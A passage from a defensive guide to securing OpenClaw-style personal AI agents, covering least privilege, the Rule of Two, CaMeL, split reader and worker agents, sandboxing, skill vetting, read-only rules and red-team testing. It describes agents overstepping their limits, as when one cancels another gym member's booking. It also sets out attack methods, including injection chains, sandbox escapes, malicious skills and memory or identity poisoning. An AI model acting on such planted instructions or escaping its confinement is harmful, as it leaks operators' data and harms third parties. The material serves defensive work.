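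Some researchers therefore set permissions separately for each task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes one such system and tests it on AgentDojo, the set of everyday agent tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the limits reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use. Another test assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 14 (78%) required the same kind of action as the operator's task. For example, an agent that has to change a scheduled payment needs permission to do so, and an attacker can use that permission to change the payment differently.

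### Cutting functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls the general problem "excessive agency" and divides it into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. An operator can check each tool for these in order, as in this table for the example assistant.

| Tool | Functions to remove | Permissions to keep | Actions that need approval |
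|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Deleting messages, creating forwarding rules | Reading the customer inbox, sending from the assistant's address | Sending an attachment outside the company |
| Calendar | Deleting other people's events | Seeing when staff are free, adding meetings | Inviting more than ten people |
| Customer database | Exporting, editing | Reading names, phone numbers and order status | Reading more than 20 records in a day |
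| Cloud servers | Everything except fetching the report | Reading one folder | None |

Removing a function is the easiest of these steps, because the operator needs no rules for a tool that no longer exists. The cloud key still needs narrow permissions, because a thief who had it would use it directly rather than through the assistant's tool. If the cloud service limits the key to one folder, the thief can reach only that folder with it.

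The operator can start the assistant with almost no permissions and add one whenever a legitimate job fails for lack of it. Many jobs will fail in the first week, so this takes some patience. After a month, the services' logs should show which permissions the assistant has never used, and the operator can withdraw those.

Least privilege also limits damage when there is no attacker. If Summer Yue's agent had held a read-only token, it could not have deleted her mail, even after the software dropped her instruction to wait.

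### A cancelled gym booking

No attacker was involved when an AI agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The AI Incident Database's *Gym members* dates the incident to 30 April 2026, although it became widely known only in August. Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, had asked his OpenClaw agent to book gym classes, and it found a way to book them several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class, and it cancelled another person's place on the list.

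According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, Bird asked the agent to put the person back, and it replied that it could not. He then had it write to the software provider about the flaw. Schneier writes in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) that he used to give this sort of example in talks as a hypothetical. The genie in the title grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want.

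The security company Aikido built an imitation of the booking system to see whether this would happen again. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 got around the booking limit in nine of ten runs, five times after only the first message. In two runs, it cancelled another member's reservation. The researchers never told it to exploit a flaw. They had not turned on the model's extended reasoning, and they thought that doing so would have led to more refusals. With only ten runs, two cancellations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

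All three of OWASP's excesses contributed. The agent could send any request to the gym's server, when it only needed to list classes and book them for Bird. The server let one member's login cancel another member's reservation, a flaw Bird could not have fixed. The agent also made a change it could not undo, without first asking Bird. A booking tool with no cancel function would have protected the other member despite the flaw.

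### The Rule of Two

The assistant does not need all of its permissions at once, so software can remove some of them when the risk increases. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October 2025, gives a simple rule for deciding which. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
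- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also includes changes such as deleting a file, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says that the agent should not act autonomously and that a person or another reliable check must supervise it.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary mail assistant called Email-Bot. An operator can remove A by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders. The operator can remove B by running the bot in a test environment with no sensitive data. The operator can remove C by letting the bot send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

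An agent's configuration can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and no private data. When it needs the company's internal systems, the software turns off its communication tools and does not turn them back on. Any hostile instructions from the web remain in the context and may spoil the agent's answer, but the agent no longer has a tool for sending the private data out.

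*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle more strictly. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any harmful action. The gateway has to enforce this by removing tools, not by telling the model to be careful. A new session can safely restore the tools only if no outsider's text carries over, for example in a memory file.

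The rule is easy to apply, but Meta acknowledges that it does not prevent an agent's own mistakes or make up for excessive privileges. It therefore would not have protected the other gym member. Meta also expects the rule to work poorly for some useful agents, including those that run in the background when nobody is available to approve their actions, such as an assistant that checks mail at 3:00 a.m.

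### Planning before reading

An agent can keep its tools and still resist injected instructions if it chooses its steps before reading any outside content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The assistant commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss at a known address. Text in a calendar invitation can change the email's content, but it cannot add a step or change the recipient.

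CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), develops this idea further. Suppose the managing director asks the assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and send it to a colleague, Anna:

1. A planning model, which receives the director's request but not the supplier's email, writes a short program for the task.
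2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
4. The software stores the date under a label and records where it came from. The planning model can refer to the label but never receives the date itself.
5. Before sending the message, the software checks whether its policy allows data from that source to go to Anna.

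An instruction in the supplier's email cannot make the assistant open the customer database, because the program contains no such step, though the supplier can still give a false date. Protection is weaker if the model without tools has to read private data alongside a hostile email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that answers an email using information from other recent messages. An injection could lead it to include private details in the reply in invisible characters.

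Some tasks cannot be done this way. If the director asks the assistant to do whatever a letter requires, nobody can write the program before reading the letter. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 works, identifies this as a drawback of designs that isolate the planner from what the agent reads.

### The cost in completed tasks

*AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Without a defence, 30.66% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL reduced this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 63.54% to 29.97%.

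In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models with adaptive attacks. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most. The size of the reduction varied greatly with the type of work. The table gives their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 without an attack, converted from percentages. Progent, the other defence shown, restricts the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request and can update the restrictions as the agent works.

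| Type of task | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 9 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Slack | 20 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Travel | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

With CaMeL, the agent completed no fewer of the travel tasks, but it could no longer do three quarters of the Slack tasks it had been able to do. Many of those require the agent to read a web page or a message and pass the contents on to someone else, which is the kind of transfer a security policy has to restrict. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) cites a similar result for another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of the Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of these tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

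Switching to another model does not seem to solve this. DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 20 of the 21 Slack tasks without a defence and only four with CaMeL. The benefit also depends on the model. Adaptive attacks on Haiku in the Slack tests succeeded only 3.8% of the time without a defence, so Haiku completed 15 fewer tasks with CaMeL in exchange for removing a fairly small risk. That is a poor trade for an agent that only posts lunch menus, but it could still be a good one for an agent that holds a cloud key.

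Later designs reduce task completion much less. AgentSys, which organises the agent's memory to keep outside text separate, completed 64.36% of tasks, while 0.78% of attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE, which allows a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it traces back to the user. On a harder set of open-ended tasks, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% without a defence, 43.3% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent. Adaptive attacks succeeded 59.1% of the time without a defence and 2.9% with ROPE. These results are encouraging, but each team tested its own system.

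Planning in advance also costs money. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, the models produced about 35 times as much text, because the planner had to prepare for every screen the agent might encounter. Running the models cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with Microsoft's FIDES.

An operator can get some protection just by wording requests precisely, for example "Pay this invoice, €400, to our usual printer" instead of "deal with this invoice". With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, Ma and colleagues' fixed attacks succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request specified the action and all its details, and in 63.9% when the agent had to find details such as the amount or recipient in outside content. The rate was 87.5%, though across only 24 cases, when the request left the action itself to that content, as in "do all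 the tasks on my to-do list".

### Dividing the example assistant in two

The example company can get much of this protection without a research system. Its assistant had 60 paths from an outsider's text to leaked data. The company can replace it with two agents that run on separate gateways and use separate accounts.

| Agent | Sources outsiders can write to | Stores | Outlets | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
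| Reader | Inbox, shared chat workspace, direct messages, web pages | Mailbox | Web requests | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 |
| Worker | None | Files, calendar, customer database, cloud key | Email, chat posts | 0 × 4 × 2 = 0 |

The reader agent summarises messages and web pages for the operator, but cannot delete or send mail. The worker agent looks up customers, arranges meetings, fetches reports and sends messages, and accepts instructions only from the operator. A hostile email can still reach the reader agent, but that agent has no access to the customer database or the cloud key.

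The reader's four remaining paths all lead from the mailbox to a web request, so it still has all three properties in Meta's rule. For a travel assistant with a similar problem, Meta suggests allowing only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones the agent constructed. The company could also split the reader again, so that one agent has the mailbox and another has web access. Neither would have a complete path, but neither could check a website that a customer mentioned in an email. In both designs, the operator should see the summaries as plain text, with images and link previews off, or the display becomes another way for data to get out.

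This works only if the reader cannot pass free text to the worker. If the reader could send a written summary, an instruction in an email could end up in it, and the worker would receive that instruction along with any private mail the reader had copied. Four sources could then reach all five stores and the worker's two outlets, which makes 40 paths, or 44 with the reader's own four. If the worker could also write back to the reader, all 60 paths would return.

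The reader can instead send the worker a record with a few fixed fields. For a customer who wants to meet, these might be the type of request (chosen from a short list), the customer number and a date. Ordinary software rejects anything else, including a date with a sentence after it. The operator can tell the worker in advance to offer a free time whenever a valid meeting record arrives. The worker sends the offer to the address in the customer database, never to one the reader found in an email.

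Free text can also reach the worker by less obvious routes. Outsiders write the titles of calendar invitations, and a customer database often has a notes field with complaints pasted into it. The worker's calendar tool should therefore return only times, and its database tool should leave out the notes. The worker should get its files from a folder that only staff can write to, and it must not share memory files with the reader. The operator can also break the separation by pasting one of the reader's summaries into the worker's chat.

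Fixed fields can still contain false values. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that storing untrusted data separately from the planner, as CaMeL does, reduced the success rate of attacks that plant false values, from 49.1% to 25.0%. A hostile email might make the reader report the wrong customer number, and the worker would then offer a meeting to someone who had not asked for one. That mistake is minor, and the company can apologise for it. Software can prevent many such errors by checking that the customer number matches the sender's email address.

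### What a person can check

Some requests, such as a customer asking for an unusual discount or a copy of an old contract, won't fit into a record. The operator can read the reader's summary, decide what to do and give the worker an order in their own words. This puts a person between the outsider and the action, as Meta's rule requires when an agent needs all three properties.

*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that letting users approve specific data transfers restored some tasks that strict policies had blocked, with a limited loss of security.

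The protection that approval gives depends on what the approver can see. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test of a company's assistant for fixing software bugs. The assistant started work when a developer tagged a bug report, and its makers treated the tag as consent to everything the assistant did afterwards. The testers hid instructions in bug reports so that the assistant received them but they did not appear on the page the developer read. The testers concluded that user approval is not a reliable security boundary.

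The developer in that test approved the job before the assistant had proposed any action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful person looking at the finished message can miss data hidden in invisible characters, so software should remove these first. The approval request also has to explain what the action means. Bird might have approved "cancel reservation 4417", but he would probably have refused "cancel another member's place".

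Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Meta mentions users who confirm a warning blindly. Neither says how often this happens, but the time approvals take suggests why it does. If the assistant takes 150 actions a day and each needs a 20-second approval, the operator spends 50 minutes a day on approvals. Five requests a day would take less than two minutes, and the operator would be more likely to notice an unusual one.

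The operator should require human approval only for rare actions that are hard to reverse, and use narrow permissions for the rest. If nobody answers a request, the software should leave the action undone. If a job runs at 3:00 a.m. and its requests can't wait until morning, the operator has to decide in advance whether the agent may do that job without approval.

### Whether a restricted agent is worth having

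In *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous*, Dania Durnas of Aikido argues that restricting the agent defeats its purpose. She writes that taking away its capabilities makes it safer but leaves ChatGPT "with extra steps". She considers OpenClaw "only useful when it's dangerous" and advises against using it.

People install these agents partly to have them read a message, work out what it calls for and do it without further instructions. Separating reading from acting removes most of that ability. On open-ended tasks, for example, Progent fell from 46.7% to 6.7%.

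But a lot of useful work, including the homework reminders and the iPad request, does not need that freedom. An agent that watches for homework emails needs only to read one mailbox and send plain text to one parent. For the iPad request, the agent can fix the steps and the recipient before it opens any mail, so the worst a hostile email could do is make it tell the brother about the wrong iPad. The restricted homework agent would still notice the school's email when it arrived, whereas ChatGPT in a browser tab would not have been watching the inbox.

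The example company would lose more than the family would. Its assistant could still summarise the mail, arrange meetings, answer routine requests and fetch the monthly report, but a person would have to deal with every customer whose request did not fit the form. Staff can easily handle three of these a day, but if there are 300, the managing director will be tempted to let the reader write to the worker directly. Before doing so, the director would need to remove the worker's access to the customer database and the cloud key.

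## Containing commands, skills and memory

The example company's reader and worker agents have narrow tools, such as a calendar tool that returns only times, but a shell command can do anything the operating system allows the agent's process to do. If the model makes one bad decision, a command can read every file and use any saved login the process can access, and install a program that keeps running after the conversation ends.

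In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues at HiddenLayer (2026) found that many of OpenClaw's apparent tools were really one command tool with different text typed into it. An operator who allowed two harmless-looking tools might therefore have given the agent shell access both times. The researchers recommend separate functions with fixed inputs, which software can check. An agent whose job needs no commands should not have the command tool.

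### From a WhatsApp message to the host

In July 2026 The Hacker News' *Researcher Details WhatsApp-to-Host Attack Chain Using Three OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) described how three faults could combine. Chinmohan Nayak, who found them, showed that an outsider's WhatsApp message could end with the outsider's code running on the host, the real machine outside the sandbox. The attacker needed no earlier access. Once the model had acted on the message, each flaw removed one barrier:

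1. OpenClaw strips dangerous environment variables before it runs a command, but its filter missed some, so the attacker's settings reached the command.
2. Git, a program that copies code and records its versions, accepts an unusual kind of address that makes it start another program. OpenClaw's list of blocked inputs did not cover it.
3. The sandbox refused to open certain folders that hold credentials, but it would open the folder above them, with everything inside. One such parent folder also contained Docker's control connection, which gives a program control of the host.

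OpenClaw fixed all three flaws in version 2026.6.6. Its maintainers said the practical impact depended on the operator's configuration and on whether less trusted input could reach the faulty code. This caveat is fair, because an agent that has no command tool, or that ignores messages from strangers on WhatsApp, would have been much harder to attack this way.

All three flaws were gaps in blocklists, a problem that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is meant to avoid. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes a check that follows this principle. It still blocks known credential folders, but by default it also refuses any folder outside a short list of approved locations.

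### Five ways to contain a command

An operator can confine commands with a restricted user account, a command allowlist, a container, a virtual machine or a separate computer.

| Containment | What it stops | What it leaves open | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted user account | Reading the operator's private files | The agent's own files and logins, and the network | The operator has to create it |
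| Command allowlist | Programs that are not on the list | Harmful uses of programs that are | Off in OpenClaw as of May 2026 |
| Container | Access to files outside chosen folders | Flaws in the container software or the host's operating system, which it shares | Off in OpenClaw, on in NanoClaw |
| Virtual machine | Most attacks on the host's operating system | Shared folders and the network | The operator has to create it |
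| Separate computer | Direct access to files on the operator's computer | Other machines on the same network | The operator has to provide it |

If the agent is logged in to a mailbox, a hostile email can make it misuse that mailbox from inside any of the five environments. They protect the machine and whatever else is on it, but the accounts still need the narrow permissions and outgoing checks that apply to any agent.

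OpenClaw 2.0 still leaves sandboxing off by default, according to the technology site TechSpot. NanoClaw, a smaller agent that its developer built partly in response to OpenClaw's security problems, runs agents in containers from the start. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing*, once the operator turns sandboxing on, commands run in a container with no network connection, cannot change the container's system files and work in a folder separate from the agent's own.

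The operator also has to choose which sessions to sandbox. The `non-main` setting covers every session except the agent's main one, and `all` covers the main one too. The Hacker News advises sandboxing at least the non-main sessions, which suits an operator who types trusted requests in the main session. An agent that checks mail needs `all`, because OpenClaw's "Proactive check" normally runs in the main session. If that check reads the inbox under `non-main`, a stranger's email would be in the same session as an unsandboxed shell.

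Even then, the gateway and the secrets it holds stay on the host. The `tools.elevated` setting lets chosen commands run outside the sandbox, and an operator may turn it on to fix one failing job and then forget to turn it off. Some jobs will also fail without a network connection, including any that install software. An operator who needs the network for one task should enable it only for the agent doing that task.

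The best way to check these settings is to test them. McCauley and colleagues found that OpenClaw's settings page could show the web-fetching tool as off when it was on, because the page displayed "false" for any option the operator had never set. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` prints the settings in force. The operator can then ask the agent to read a harmless file outside its permitted folders and confirm that the attempt fails.

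### Why command lists fail

A May 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists "YOLO", which requires no approval, as the default setting for commands on the host. Operators can switch to a `cautious` or `deny-all` preset, and `openclaw exec-policy show` displays the current policy. Version 2.0 also added one-time approvals that expire when an automation's behaviour changes.

An allowlist of commands is harder to write than an allowlist of senders. Allowing Python, for example, allows almost anything, because Python can run code included in the command itself. OpenClaw has a strict mode that asks for approval in such cases. OSV also describes a weakness in OpenClaw's Mac software, which could accept a program because its name matched an entry on the list. An attacker's file called `echo` could pass as the system command. Listing the program's full path fixes this, much as an operator lists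 a sender's account ID instead of a display name.

The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) reports that commands could get past the list because the shell changed their text after OpenClaw had approved them. The security company Cyera found this flaw and three others, and named the four Claw Chain. Two of the others affected OpenShell, one of the sandboxes OpenClaw can use. OpenClaw checked that a file was inside the permitted folder and opened it a moment later, so an attacker who redirected the path in between could read or write files outside the folder. The fourth flaw let a program claim the operator's rights by setting a label that OpenClaw did not verify. OpenClaw fixed all four in version 2026.4.22.

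The attacker in Claw Chain already had code running in the sandbox, but needed more flaws to complete a takeover that would have been immediate without it. A sandbox is therefore still worth having, provided the operator installs updates. Workplace products have similar problems. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, reports that researchers got Anthropic's Claude Cowork out of its confinement and reached files on a Mac, and that Anthropic had only partly fixed the problem.

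An agent that must run commands and also reads strangers' text is safer in a container inside a virtual machine or on a separate computer, because code that escapes the container then reaches a machine with little on it. The operator should not share a home folder with that machine or leave it logged in to other computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, who found the exposed gateways in January and later became OpenClaw's security adviser, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* that there is "no perfectly secure set-up".

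### Skills written by strangers

An operator can also let in an outsider's code by installing a skill. Skills come from ClawHub (OpenClaw's public marketplace), other sites or users themselves. Whoever installs one has to trust its author, anyone who can change it later and the site that distributes it.

In January 2026 Cisco examined a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" with its own skill scanner, which reported nine problems, two of them critical. The skill told the agent to run a command that sent data to a server outside the user's control, without notifying the user. It also included text meant to make the model bypass its safety rules. Someone had inflated the skill's ranking to first in the marketplace, so its apparent popularity was not evidence that it was safe.

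At that time anyone with a GitHub account could publish on ClawHub. McCauley and colleagues found no way to tell a skill that officially supported a service such as Slack from a badly written or malicious one. Several skills contained instructions for the agent to download Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords and personal data from Macs. Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills.

OpenClaw responded in February by having VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, check the skills on ClawHub, and it blocks those flagged as malicious. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported in June that more had got through, including two that stole data from Macs. Before the operator installs a plugin (an extension to OpenClaw itself), version 2.0 shows where it comes from. This helps operators spot imitations of a known publisher but gives them little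 evidence of whether an unknown publisher is honest.

A skill can do harm through its written instructions or its scripts, and a careful model protects much better against harmful instructions than against harmful scripts. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested both on a working OpenClaw installation in April 2026. They planted harmful instructions in the text of some skills and harmful code in the scripts of others, then gave the agent an ordinary request that used the skill. The table shows how often the agent carried out the harmful action.

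| Model | Harmful text in the skill | Harmful script in the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 almost never followed the harmful text, but the scripts succeeded every time because the model ran them without reading them. One skill correctly looked up the location of an internet address while its script deleted the agent's whole working folder in the background. GPT-5.4 did better because it sometimes read a script first and refused to run it.

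The operator should therefore read every file in a skill, including the scripts, and keep a local copy of the version they read, so that the author's later changes don't reach the agent unreviewed. Someone who can't read code can ask a colleague to check it, or use only skills that contain nothing but text. The scripts should run in a container without a network connection. OpenClaw's sandbox also does not pass on the host's environment variables, so a script inside it cannot find API keys in the environment unless the operator adds them. Writing a simple skill, such as one that reports the weather, may be quicker than checking an existing one.

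### How planted text outlasts the conversation

A hostile email can do lasting harm if it gets the agent to save something. Wang and colleagues call what an agent keeps between sessions its persistent state, and divide it into three kinds. *Capability* is the skills folder, which determines what the agent can do. *Identity* covers `SOUL.md`, `IDENTITY.md`, `USER.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which describe the agent, its operator and its rules. *Knowledge* is `MEMORY.md`, which holds the facts and habits the agent has recorded.

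Each kind allows a different deception. In one test, the researchers had the agent record that its operator regularly refunded a batch of customers. When a later message asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent issued the refunds without asking for confirmation, although it had asked when its memory held no record of this habit. In another, they saved an attacker's web address in `USER.md` as the operator's backup location. When someone later asked the agent to back up its API credentials, it sent them to that address. It still identified the credentials as sensitive, but treated the destination as approved.

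The agent ran on a Mac Mini with a live Gmail account, the payment service Stripe in test mode and local files. Wang and colleagues chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as sending out a passport scan or permanently deleting mail. They planted text in one session and triggered it in another, except when they planted it in the current conversation. They ran 88 cases five times on each model and counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

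| Planted material | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Knowledge | 89.2% | 83.3% | 80.8% | 44.2% |
| Identity | 85.4% | 75.4% | 63.1% | 33.1% |
| Capability | 88.5% | 71.5% | 57.7% | 55.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's architecture, not in a particular model. The rise for all four models supports this, but the choice of model still matters, since false knowledge worked half as often on Opus 4.6 as on Sonnet 4.5. Opus acted on 40% of false facts planted in the current conversation and 80% of those already in `MEMORY.md`, probably because a note in the file looks like something the agent has already established.

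These rates are better evidence of what happens after a model has followed injected instructions once, at least for models from early 2026, than of how likely an outsider is to get text into the files. The researchers sent their planted text as ordinary Telegram prompts, on the channel the operator would use, and installed the harmful skills themselves. An email from a stranger would first have to get past the model's resistance to injected instructions.

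### Defences that are only text

Wang and colleagues then tried several defences on Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model. They stored facts about risk in its memory, for example that refunds are irreversible, or added rules about caution to `AGENTS.md`. They also tried GuardianClaw, a security skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before any serious action.

| Defence | Nothing planted | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
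|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts about risk in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Rules in `AGENTS.md` | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Security skill, installed only | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
| Security skill, loaded every session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist worked best against false facts and false contacts, probably because it made the agent examine the action itself instead of the claims in its files. But it did little unless the researchers loaded it at the start of every session, because the agent did not open it unprompted. An operator who installs a security skill but doesn't load it each session therefore gets little of the benefit. None of these defences did much against scripts, which run without the model checking them.

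The last defence was to instruct the agent to show the operator any lasting change to its memory and identity files and wait for approval. On average across the four models, the share of planted text saved by the agent fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. The share of legitimate updates saved also fell, from 100% to about 6%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a basic conflict between letting an agent learn and keeping it safe.

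The conflict may be milder in everyday use. The test counted an update as blocked if the agent had not made it, but the instruction told the agent to wait, so many of the blocked legitimate updates may only have needed an operator's approval. The larger problem is that this protection is only text in `AGENTS.md`, so it has the same weakness as Summer Yue's instruction to wait before deleting mail.

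### Instructions that keep arriving

McCauley and colleagues showed that an attacker can keep control of an agent by writing only a few lines. The script from their hostile web page added these lines to `HEARTBEAT.md`, the checklist that OpenClaw then read every 30 minutes. The lines told the agent to visit the researchers' server, look for new tasks and carry them out. Closing the conversation or starting a new one did not stop this. At a later check, the agent fetched an order to send out the file with its API keys, and it sent the file.

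OpenClaw did not ask for approval or confine the command. Scheduled jobs have since replaced the heartbeat, and planted text could persist in their private notes in the same way. According to The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026), outsiders could also write text into an exposed gateway's logs, and the agent might read those logs later while troubleshooting. Version 2026.2.13 fixed that flaw.

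In case 10 of *Agents of Chaos*, the planted instructions were stored outside the agent's machine, on a GitHub page. A researcher who was not the operator of the agent, Ash, persuaded it to help write the page as a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the page in its memory file, and the researcher could still edit it. The researcher later added "holidays", each with its own rules for how agents should behave, and Ash followed them. It tried to make other agents shut down, removed people from the server and sent emails that its operator had not authorised. It also shared the page with another agent, which could have spread the rules further.

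The link stayed the same while the page behind it changed, so nobody had to break into anything or change Ash's files again. An operator who compared the memory file with last week's copy would have found no difference.

### Fixing the rules in place

McCauley and colleagues borrow a principle from operating systems, known as "write xor execute", under which a region of memory may be writable or may contain instructions to run, but never both at once. For an agent, this means that the files containing its rules should be ones it cannot change. An operator can put this into practice in five steps:

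1. **Separate rules from notes.** Standing instructions, skills and scheduled prompts belong in files that only the operator can write to. Anything the agent needs to remember belongs in another file, which the instructions describe as information and never as orders.
2. **Make the rules read-only in software.** With OpenClaw's sandbox on, setting `workspaceAccess` to `ro` lets commands read the agent's folder but not change it, and disables the tools for writing and editing files. The operator should then ask the agent to add a harmless line to `AGENTS.md` and check that the file is unchanged.
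3. **Record every version.** Git can store each approved version of the rules, the notes, the skills and the gateway's configuration. The records should be on an account or machine the agent cannot write to, or an intruder could alter the history as well.
4. **Review the differences.** Before accepting a change, the operator reads what is new since the last approved version and finds out where it came from.
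5. **Load no instructions from outside links.** If a document contains useful rules, the operator reads it and copies the text into a local file. Rules and memory should contain no link that the agent is supposed to obey.

An intruder who can change an agent's configuration may not need to break the sandbox. In the one-click attack in MITRE's catalogue, the attacker escaped the sandbox by changing the agent's settings through the gateway. OpenClaw's published configuration for sandboxed sessions denies the tools that control the gateway and create scheduled jobs, and the operator should leave both denied.

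The review should concentrate on new email and web addresses, new trusted people, and phrases such as "the usual" that make an unusual action seem routine. An operator can check a supposed refund habit against the payment records, but there is no such record for a new backup address, so only the person who supposedly chose it can confirm it. This is one reason to distrust the identity files most, even though planting false knowledge succeeded more often on all four models.

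Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) explains that version 2.0 stores sessions and transcripts in a database instead of text files, so Git will show that the file has changed but not which sentence. Sessions and transcripts need separate backups. The release also has an Incognito mode, off by default, which keeps a conversation out of the normal transcript and automatic memory. This mode suits sessions in which the agent reads unfamiliar web pages, but the agent's tools can still write files, so the rules have to be read-only in this mode too.

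Read-only rules make an agent less convenient to use. An agent that cannot edit its folder cannot record that the operator prefers short replies, so someone has to add that line by hand. A family whose agent reports homework may need to do this twice a month. An agent that does many kinds of work could propose dozens of notes a day, and an operator who accepts them all without reading them delays an attack but does not prevent it.

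The example company can avoid most of this work because only one of its two agents benefits from keeping memory between sessions. The reader summarises mail from strangers and doesn't need to remember earlier mail, so it can start every session from the same files and discard whatever it wrote. The worker benefits from remembering, for example, that a customer prefers mornings. It receives only the operator's requests and a few fixed fields from the reader, so its notes should be short enough for the managing director to read once a week.

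## Testing the agent, deciding whether to run it and responding to a compromise

The example company has now split its assistant into two agents, restricted their tools and made their rules read-only. Before either agent deals with real customers, the managing director should have someone attack a copy of it to check whether these measures work.

OpenClaw's built-in check, `openclaw security audit --deep`, is a sensible place to start because it is quick and catches known mistakes, but it can still miss errors. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's defences in February 2026 and found that permissions apply at several levels (global, agent, session and tool), with complicated precedence rules. An operator can therefore write a valid policy that permits something they meant to forbid. Testing the agent can reveal this mistake, which the audit misses because it has no way to compare the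 policy with what the operator intended.

### A copy with fake secrets

The copy should have the same software version, model and settings as the real agent, and run on a spare computer or a virtual machine. It needs its own test accounts. Copying the gateway's folder also copies its live tokens and chat sessions, so a successful test attack could send messages to real customers. The tester should replace every credential before starting the copy.

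The mailbox, files and customer database should contain realistic invented material, with a different fake secret in each. If a secret appears elsewhere, the tester knows which store it came from. The tester also needs a web server whose log they can read, and an outside account on each channel.

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| False sender | Writes from an unlisted account under the operator's display name, restarts the gateway and writes again | Neither message starts a run |
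| Too much authority | Uses an approved colleague's account to order something only the director may order | The software refuses or asks the director |
| Hostile content | Puts a harmless instruction in an email, an attachment, a contact's name, a calendar title and a web page | Nothing on the system or the test server shows that the agent followed it |
| Outlets | Uses the operator's account to order the agent to send a fake secret through each outlet | The secret does not arrive |
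| Memory | Has an email ask the agent to save a false note, restarts the gateway and requests a job to which the note applies | The files are unchanged and the job runs normally |

The false-sender test includes a restart because OpenClaw's five allowlist flaws took effect when an extension looked up names at startup.

In the outlet test, the operator gives the order, so the model has little reason to refuse and the result depends mainly on the software. If the operator cannot get a fake key out through a web request, a hostile email should not be able to either. The message tool is an outlet that is easy to miss. According to OpenClaw, it lets an agent send messages to other conversations and messaging services by default, so an order in Slack can produce a message on Telegram. The tester should try this between every pair of channels.

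If the email in the memory test fails to plant the note, the tester should add it by hand and continue, to see what would happen if a later attack did plant it. An attack can also leave something in the skills, scheduled jobs or configuration, so the tester should compare these with the approved copies.

### Inspecting the system instead of asking the agent

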